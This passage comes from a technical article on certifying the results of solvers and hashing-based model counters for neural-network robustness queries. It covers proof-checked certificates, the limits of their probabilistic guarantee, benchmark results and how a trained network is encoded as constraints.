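Running benchmarks through the certification pipeline also exposed a bug in its developers' own solver. When a neuron's output was false, the solver reversed the signs of the neuron's literals but did not update the records used to track them, so it drew wrong conclusions. Conventional testing would have struggled to find this bug.

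### What the proof guarantees for a random count

A hashing-based counter repeatedly adds random parity constraints, lists the few remaining solutions and scales up. Tan and colleagues designed a certificate for this procedure, and Yang and colleagues extended it to neurons. A trusted source gives the same random bits to the counter and the checker, so both construct the same parity constraints. At the default settings, there are nine rounds. For each one, the certificate normally contains:

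- the number of parity constraints used, m
- at least 73 different solutions that satisfy the formula and the first m − 1 constraints
- a list of fewer than 73 solutions that satisfy the formula and all m constraints.

The checker evaluates the formula on every listed solution, then requires a proof that the last list is complete. The longer list is needed because the guarantee applies only to the first m at which fewer than 73 solutions remain. The counter may call its solver many times to find m, but each round needs only one proof that no further solutions exist. If the whole formula has fewer than 73 solutions, a complete list of them is enough.

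Tan and colleagues proved the guarantee in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs. The guarantee applies when the formula, the tolerance ε and the error probability δ are fixed before the random bits are drawn. The probability that the checker accepts a count outside the tolerance is then at most δ, however faulty the counter is. If the counter would supply a valid certificate for every possible draw, the checker also returns a count within the tolerance with probability at least 1 − δ.

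The proof bounds the chance of failure in a single round at 36%. The median of nine rounds can be wrong only if at least five fail, which has a probability of at most 18.9%. With seven rounds the bound would be 21.7%, above the default δ of 0.2.

The theorem guarantees that a wrong count is certified on at most 20% of draws of the random bits. It does not guarantee that a particular certified count is right, or even that 80% of certified counts are. A malicious counter could submit a certificate only when the bits led to a bad estimate, and the theorem would still hold even though every count it certified was wrong. The guarantee also doesn't hold if a user keeps redrawing the bits until a convenient count appears. It depends on a fair source of bits and on the separate checker for completeness proofs, which has its own correctness proof.

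### How many queries the pipeline certified

For counting, Yang and colleagues used the 960 robustness queries from NPAQ's benchmark, with limits of 5,000 seconds and 16 GB of memory per query. The comparison in the earlier section on solvers used the 125 of these queries that have no violation, and the solving rows add proof checking to that comparison.

| Task and tool | Answered | Answered and certified |
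|---|---|---|
| Solving, CaDiCaL from clauses | 77 of 125 | 77 (62%) |
| Solving, RoundingSat from inequalities | 123 of 125 | 67 (54%) |
| Solving, CryptoMiniSat-BNN | 125 of 125 | 124 (99%) |
| Counting from clauses | 663 of 960 | 41 (4%) |
| Counting with native neurons | 832 of 960 | 827 (86%) |

On queries that both pipelines certified, the new pipeline was on average nine times as fast as CaDiCaL with its checker and 18 times as fast as RoundingSat with its checker. For counting, it was on average 218 times as fast as the older pipeline, but this average covers at most 41 queries because the older pipeline certified no more than that. The difference in how many queries each pipeline certified is better evidence of progress.

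Most of the improvement in counting comes from the checking stage. The older certificates are very large because they must list a value for every variable, including the huge number of auxiliary variables in the clauses. On a general benchmark without this problem, Tan and colleagues' checker had certified 1,018 of 1,202 counts.

The native counter answered more queries when it did not produce certificates, 868 instead of 832, even with only 4 GB of memory. In the same comparison, the exact counter Ganak answered 424 from clauses, and PBCount, which works on linear inequalities, answered none. Yang and colleagues also compared their solver with MiniSatCS without proofs. Both answered all 960 yes-or-no queries, with their solver taking at most 75 seconds and MiniSatCS at most 309.

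Trying every input is also feasible on these queries, and doing so with the deployed code would test the encoding too. Certificates matter more for regions too large to enumerate, which this benchmark doesn't include.

### From trained network to constraints

The certified pipeline begins with a file of neurons whose thresholds are already whole numbers, and no proof connects that file to the trained network. An encoder that rounds incorrectly, mishandles ties or misstates the property would still produce a valid certificate, but for a different problem from the one intended.

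Native neurons reduce this risk. In the older pipelines, a separate program expands each neuron into thousands of clauses, and an error there would also go unnoticed. The new file contains one line per neuron, and a second, independently written encoder could reproduce those lines for comparison.

The certificate for a large count can also be used to test the encoding. Its nine rounds list at least 657 supposed violations, possibly with repeats, and anyone can run them through the deployed network. If any of them is not a violation, the encoding is wrong. This test can't reveal violations that the formula leaves out, so the thresholds also need a direct check.
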